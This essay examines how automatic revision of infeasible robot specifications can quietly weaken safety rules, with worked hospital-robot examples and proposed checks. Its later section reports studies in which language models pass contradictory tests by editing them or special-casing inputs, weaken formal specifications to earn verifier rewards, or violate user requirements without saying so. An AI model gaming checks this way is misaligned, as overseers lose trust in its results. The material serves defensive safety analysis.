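> The medicine can't reach the ward within 60 seconds of the robot leaving its dock, because the dry route takes 80 seconds and the robot is not allowed in the wet corridor. There are five options. (1) Someone who is free now collects the medicine at the pharmacy in 20 seconds and walks to the ward by the dry route, arriving about 3 seconds late. (2) Someone leaves the ward to meet the robot 20 metres away, and the medicine arrives about 14 seconds late. (3) The robot delivers to the ward 20 seconds late. (4) You suggest something else.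 (5) The errand is cancelled. The robot is already driving to the pharmacy and will deliver to the ward (option 3) if nobody answers.

The first sentence states when the clock starts, so a user who meant a minute from the pickup can correct the mistake under option 4. The revisions appear in order of arrival, which prevents the robot from favouring one by putting it first, though it doesn't remove the anchoring effect. Each revision includes its drawbacks. In *Ask, Reason, Assist* (Choe, Sangeetha and colleagues, 2025), warehouse robots exchange offers of help in a similar form. Each offer states how long the robot in trouble would have to wait and how much the helper's own work would be delayed.

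The message doesn't offer the corridor, because asking a busy nurse to waive W would make a safety rule as easy to dismiss as a short delay. If nobody answers, the robot delivers to the ward, because nobody is likely to be waiting for it anywhere else.

The main problem with this message is that it takes more than half a minute to read. By then the robot has passed the pharmacy and the fastest option is gone. A nurse with a patient needs something like "Medicine 20 seconds late. Deliver, change or cancel?", with the details shown after selecting "change". But the short version puts one revision ahead of all the others, which can anchor the nurse to it.

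The hospital can avoid this trade-off for small, frequent changes by approving them in advance. For example, staff could decide that certain kinds of deliveries may be up to 30 seconds late without the robot asking. The robot would then revise the deadline within this limit, report the delay, and ask only about larger changes or changes to other requirements.

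## How a revision can weaken a safety rule

The message to the nurse leaves out the wet corridor because the ban on it (W) is a hard requirement. The ban protects people only if the revised specification still keeps the robot out of the corridor. A revision can make a safety rule useless even when nobody meant to change the rule, and sometimes without changing its formula.

### The search deletes a ban

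Kim and colleagues measure a revision only by how many literals it deletes, so their search treats removing a ban on entering a place the same as removing a requirement to visit one. In one of their illustrations, a condition combines a place to avoid with a place to visit, and they describe removing either one as a relevant relaxation for the user. In their example of a robot touring several areas, the program returned a revision that drops a visit, but two other revisions deleted equally few literals.

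The count can even favour removing the ban. Suppose a robot has to visit three rooms and stay out of a corridor:

◇*room 1* ∧ ◇*room 2* ∧ ◇*room 3* ∧ □ ¬*corridor*

Suppose a robot must visit three rooms and is banned from a corridor, but every route to the rooms leads through that corridor. The planner can drop either the three visits or the ban. If it drops as few requirements as possible, it will drop the ban. The more tasks a safety rule prevents, the more strongly this method favours removing it.

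### The rule looks like a task

Suppose the robot may use a restricted corridor only after a member of staff has authorised it:

¬*restricted* U *authorised*

The rule ¬*restricted* U *authorised* requires the robot to be authorised before it enters the corridor. Because *authorised* has no negation and looks like a goal, a program might delete it to save the robot a stop. This leaves ¬*restricted* U *true*, which allows the robot to enter immediately because "true" holds from the first moment. A filter that protected only negated literals would not prevent this, since ¬*restricted* would remain in the formula but no longer have any effect.

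In one drone task from Ping and colleagues, the drone must enter an authorisation region before it passes through a restricted gate. Their examples of safety-critical conditions are obstacle avoidance and no-fly rules. The authorisation rule is neither, so somebody would have to label it as safety-critical to stop the language model from changing it. Without the label, the model could relax the authorisation region, and the drone might pass through the gate after only flying near the region. The task was feasible, so the system never had to repair it.

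The order of two goals can matter for safety even when both goals are ordinary. In the example with two objects, Kim and colleagues note that the order could be meant to place object 2 on top of object 1. Their program proposes dropping the requirement that object 1 arrive, which would leave object 2 with nothing underneath it. That would be a poor result if object 1 were a heatproof mat and object 2 a hot pan.

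### The deadline protects someone

The deadline for urgent medicine is a safety rule, and so is a rule that preserves a battery reserve:

□(*low battery* → ◇[0,120] *charger*)

Suppose a safety rule requires the robot to reach its charger within 120 s of a low-battery warning, and the battery lasts 150 s after the warning. Extending the deadline by 30 s uses up the margin, and one more second can leave the robot stranded in front of a fire door. If the penalty for delay is a fixed amount per second, that last second adds no more to it than any other.

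A cap of less than 30 s on the extension would prevent this, but only someone who knows how long the battery lasts can set it. A program that recognises safety rules by the pattern "always avoid" would not protect either deadline, because both use "eventually".

### The rule ends before the mission does

An engineer who expects the errand to be over after 60 s might write the ban on the corridor for that period only:

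□[0,60] ¬*corridor*

The errand is still infeasible, so the program extends the deadline to 80 s and leaves the ban unchanged. The robot collects the medicine at 20 s and reaches the corridor entrance at 35 s. It waits there until 61 s, when the ban no longer applies, then crosses the wet floor and delivers the medicine at 76 s, sooner than by the dry route.

| Deadline | Corridor forbidden | Earliest delivery |
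|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 0 to 60 s | None |
| 80 s | 0 to 60 s | 76 s, through the wet corridor |
| 80 s | 0 to 80 s | 80 s, by the dry route |

Minimising the change to the deadline makes the problem worse. The dry route needs 20 more seconds, but waiting at the corridor needs only 16. A solver that minimises the extension would therefore set the deadline to 76 s, which the robot could meet only by using the wet corridor.

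Making the ban a hard requirement does not help, because the program then leaves the ban unchanged. Somebody has to extend the ban to 80 s to close the gap. A longer "always" is stricter, so a program that only relaxes requirements cannot make this correction.

The formula for Ping and colleagues' search-and-rescue flight has the same structure, because the searches and the no-fly rules all end at 60 s. If the flight had been infeasible and a repair had extended only the three search deadlines to 80 s, the formula would have allowed the drone to enter the no-fly zones during the last 20 s.

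This analysis is based on the formula, and the paper reports no such failure. Ping and colleagues also say that the drone must avoid the no-fly zones at every time step. A planner that enforced this separately from the formula would prevent the failure. Their repair example moves the deadline from 20 to 30 s. The avoidance rule in that example applies until the end of the planning horizon, so it covers the extra 10 s as long as the horizon does.

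### Nothing triggers the rule any more

Many safety rules apply only in certain situations. For example, the hospital might require the robot to check the patient's wristband at every handover:

□(*handover* → *wristband checked*)

Suppose a revision lets the robot leave the medicine in a locker, which the program records as *stored* and not as *handover*. An "if … then" formula is true whenever its first part is false, so if the robot always uses the locker, it satisfies the rule on every errand without checking any wristbands. This is a case of *vacuity*, in which a formula holds for a reason unrelated to its purpose. Kim and colleagues describe vacuity as closely related to the problem of finding out why a specification fails.

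The locker replaces one goal with another, but a pure relaxation can have the same effect. Consider a robot with two rules:

□ *camera on* ∧ □(*person detected* → *stopped*)

To save power, a program may drop the rule that the robot must keep its camera on but keep the rule that it must stop when it detects a person. With its camera off, the robot never detects anyone, so the remaining rule never requires it to stop, even if people are in front of it.

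### Small changes add up

Suppose the hospital lets its robots deliver up to 30 s late without asking. One delivery misses its 60 s deadline, and the program saves the revised deadline of 90 s as the new standard. If later errands use the allowance again, the deadline moves to 120 s and then to 150 s. Each change stays within the limit the staff approved, but together they add 90 s. A robot that replans every few seconds could make several such changes in one errand.

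Changes to different rules can also combine badly. A robot that brakes at 0.5 m/s² needs *v*² metres to stop from a speed of *v* m/s. Suppose it has these two rules:

□(*speed* ≤ 1 m/s) ∧ □(*distance to people* ≥ 1.25 m)

At the original speed limit of 1 m/s, the robot can stop within 1 m, which is less than the original minimum distance of 1.25 m. If only the speed limit changes, to 1.1 m/s, the robot needs 1.21 m and can still stop in time. It can also stop in time if only the minimum distance changes, to 1.1 m. If both change, it needs 1.21 m but may have only 1.1 m, so it can hit a person who is standing still.

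### Checking the revised specification

The simplest precaution is to exempt safety rules from revision. This keeps a search from deleting a ban that somebody has labelled as a safety rule. It doesn't prevent a rule from ending too early or losing its trigger, because neither changes the rule's formula.

A stronger check is to prove that everything the revised specification allows is safe. Let φ′ be the revised specification and *S* the full set of safety rules, written for the whole of the new mission. The condition is

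*L*(φ′) ⊆ *L*(*S*),

which means that no behaviour satisfies φ′ and breaks *S*. For the errand with its deadline at 80 s, *S* contains □[0,80] ¬*corridor*. The proof fails, and the solver can return the 76 s delivery as a counterexample. If somebody had copied the old rule, □[0,60] ¬*corridor*, into *S*, the proof would succeed, because the 76 s delivery obeys that rule.

The new mission length must be chosen carefully. If the robot's next job starts at the pharmacy, it can get there from the ward in 30 s through the corridor or 60 s by the dry route. A ban that ended at 80 s would let it take the corridor right after the handover. Writing the ban as □(*wet* → ¬*corridor*), with no end time, makes it apply whenever the floor is wet, which is the reason for the rule. But the ban then depends on a working floor sensor, because a robot that never detects the water satisfies the formula wherever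 it drives.

Often the program can add *S* to φ′ and plan again. Every plan it finds then satisfies the safety rules, and here the robot takes the dry route and delivers at 80 s. A separate proof is still useful when a program edits an automaton directly, because the automaton no longer contains the rules as separate parts.

The proof can cover every conceivable behaviour or only what this robot can do on the current map. Limiting it to the current map allows more revisions, but a rule may then hold only because a barrier happens to block the corridor, and the proof no longer applies once somebody moves the barrier.

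In *Complexity Results for Fixing Classical Models Using LTL*, Sheng and Bercher (2026) use the same kind of inclusion in classical planning. They change the preconditions and effects of a robot's actions until the resulting plans meet certain constraints. A "universal" constraint requires every plan to follow a pattern, such as never picking up a second block before putting down the first. An "existential" constraint requires at least one plan to follow the pattern.

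When the pattern is an explicit list of plans, deciding whether a limited number of changes is enough is NP-complete for existential constraints and PSPACE-complete for universal ones, which most computer scientists believe is harder. Sheng and Bercher repair the description of the robot's actions and keep the goal, so the result does not transfer directly to revised specifications, but it shows that a requirement on all plans can be much harder to handle than a requirement on one. For a single errand on a small map, the proof only requires another search through the planner's graph.

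Neither precaution can catch a rule that nobody wrote down. A user might notice the omission if the robot showed an example of what the revision newly permits. A solver can look for a behaviour that satisfies φ′ but not the original φ. But the original errand was infeasible, so every plan the robot can carry out is newly permitted, including the harmless drive along the dry route. The nurse would learn nothing about the corridor from seeing only that drive. Showing a permitted plan that enters places the intended plan avoids would be more useful. The nurse would still see only one or two plans out of many, and might approve them without looking closely.

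To find rules that have lost their trigger, the planner can search, for each "if … then" rule, for a plan in which the "if" part happens. After the locker revision no plan contains a handover, so this test would flag the wristband rule. If the revised specification allowed both a handover and the locker, the rule would pass even if the robot's chosen plan used the locker, so the program should also check whether the "if" part happens in the chosen plan. Rules that respond to the surroundings, such as stopping when a fire alarm sounds, need separate treatment because an alarm is not part of any plan.

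Comparing each revision with the original specification, rather than the latest version, prevents the deadline from drifting gradually. The second 30 s extension would count as 60 s in total and exceed the allowance. But checking each rule separately might still allow both a 10% higher speed limit and a 12% smaller minimum distance. To catch their combined effect, the list also needs a rule that the robot must always be able to stop before it reaches a person.

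### The list of safety rules

All these checks depend on a complete and correctly labelled list of safety rules. A program can withhold only the rules that carry the label, and a proof covers only the rules in *S*. The test for lost triggers and the comparison with the original can detect changes, but the program needs the list to identify the dangerous ones. Even a program that picks examples for the user needs information about which kinds of behaviour are worth showing.

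Labelling rules by their logical form would miss the authorisation rule and the protective deadlines. Rules have to be labelled by their purpose, which the formula usually doesn't record. Storing the reason next to the formula would help. An engineer who reads "no robots in the corridor while the floor is wet" can see that the rule should not end after 60 s.

Experts who write formal specifications also leave things out. *DafnyCert* (2026) cites an earlier tool that found ten specification bugs in six verified systems written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks programs against written specifications. Each bug could let an incorrect program pass verification. The paper also cites a study in which researchers made a small change that stopped a verified distributed system from filtering out duplicate requests, and the verifier still accepted the program.

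Putting every requirement on the list would avoid omissions, but then the robot could not revise anything. Even a well-made list can have this effect. If the deadline protects the patient and the ban protects people in the corridor, both belong on the list, and if the pickup and the place of handover are also fixed, nothing is left to revise. The program can then only report that two safety rules conflict, and a person has to decide which risk to accept.

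### How language models handle impossible tasks

A language model that proposes the revision could weaken a safety rule if it tends to loosen requirements it cannot meet. *Context Matters! Relaxing Goals with LLMs for Feasible 3D Scene Planning* (2025) describes a robot planner in which a language model proposes relaxed goals that fit the scene around the robot. Most of the evidence on how models treat requirements they cannot meet comes from programming and office-type tasks, so it applies only indirectly to robots.

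*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took programming tasks that come with automatic tests and changed the tests to contradict the written task. In one case, the correct answer was 2 and the altered test expected 3. The instructions told the models to give the written task priority over the tests and not to modify the tests. Any program that passes must therefore have violated the task in some way.

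In real software projects with many files, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in which one expected value was wrong. It passed 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9%. Two changes to the set-up made a large difference:

| Change | Tasks | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions to stop and explain flawed tests, instead of "pass all tests" | Short problems with contradictory tests | 92% to 1% | Over 85% to 33% |
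| An option to stop and ask for human help | Software projects with contradictory tests | 54% to 9% | 49% to 12% |

The option to ask for help had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Strict instructions also had less effect in the large projects, where GPT-5 still passed 54% of the contradictory tasks under strict instructions and 66% under looser ones. Letting models try again after a failure raised the average share of violations from 33% to 38%. Many systems that repair specifications also let the model try again.

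The methods resemble some of the ways a revision can weaken a safety rule. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, which is like deleting a ban. Making the tests read-only prevents these edits, but a model can still write a program that treats the tested inputs as special cases. Such a program passes the unchanged tests but defeats their purpose, much as the 76 s delivery obeys the unchanged ban.

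Zhong and colleagues also asked language models to detect the violations. The models caught 86–89% in the short problems but only 42–65% in the software projects. Having a second model read each revision is therefore a weak substitute for a formal check. All the models tested have since had successors, so these rates may not describe current systems.

In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train models to write programs and proofs that the programs meet a given formal specification. A model that is rewarded whenever the verifier accepts its work can earn the reward by changing the specification. It can weaken a guarantee until it is trivially true, or restrict the permitted inputs to exclude difficult ones. Ma and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies that found weakened specifications in practice when models wrote both the specification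 and the code.

Their remedy is an audit that overrides the verifier. It extracts the specification from the submitted program and compares it with the original, and any difference counts as a failure. The scores are set so that cheating never pays:

- A complete proof of the original specification scores between 2 and 3.
- An honest partial proof scores between 0 and 1.
- A proof of an altered specification scores between −1 and 0.

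A robot's program could run the same comparison on its safety rules, but it would have to allow changes to the rest of the specification. An exact comparison would also accept the ban that ends after 60 s, because nobody has altered it.

Models differ in how openly they handle conflicting requirements in everyday tasks. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models carry out 86 tasks, such as travel planning, three times each for simulated users. When a user's requirements could not all be met, GPT and Claude models generally explained the conflict and offered a feasible alternative, though some smaller versions were exceptions. Qwen models, and especially Google's, more often changed or violated requirements without making this clear. Another language model judged the transcripts. In a check across all the behaviours studied, it agreed with the majority of three human annotators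 about 84% of the time.

Before a model can report a conflict, something has to establish that the task is impossible. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) removes a tool that the task requires, such as access to a payment service, and measures whether the agent notices and stops. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) compares agents' plans with a hidden formal model of each task, and includes goals that no plan can reach. It finds little evidence that clever prompts or more elaborate agent designs make language models competent planners. If a robot has a formal planner, the planner can prove that the task is impossible without relying on the model's judgement.

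None of these experiments involved a robot whose model could relax a safety rule. The programming agents could edit files and try many tricks, so they had far more room for a harmful revision than the drone system of Ping and colleagues, which has two options. Even so, the results for GPT-5 and o3 are a good reason to add a third option that stops the repair and calls a person.
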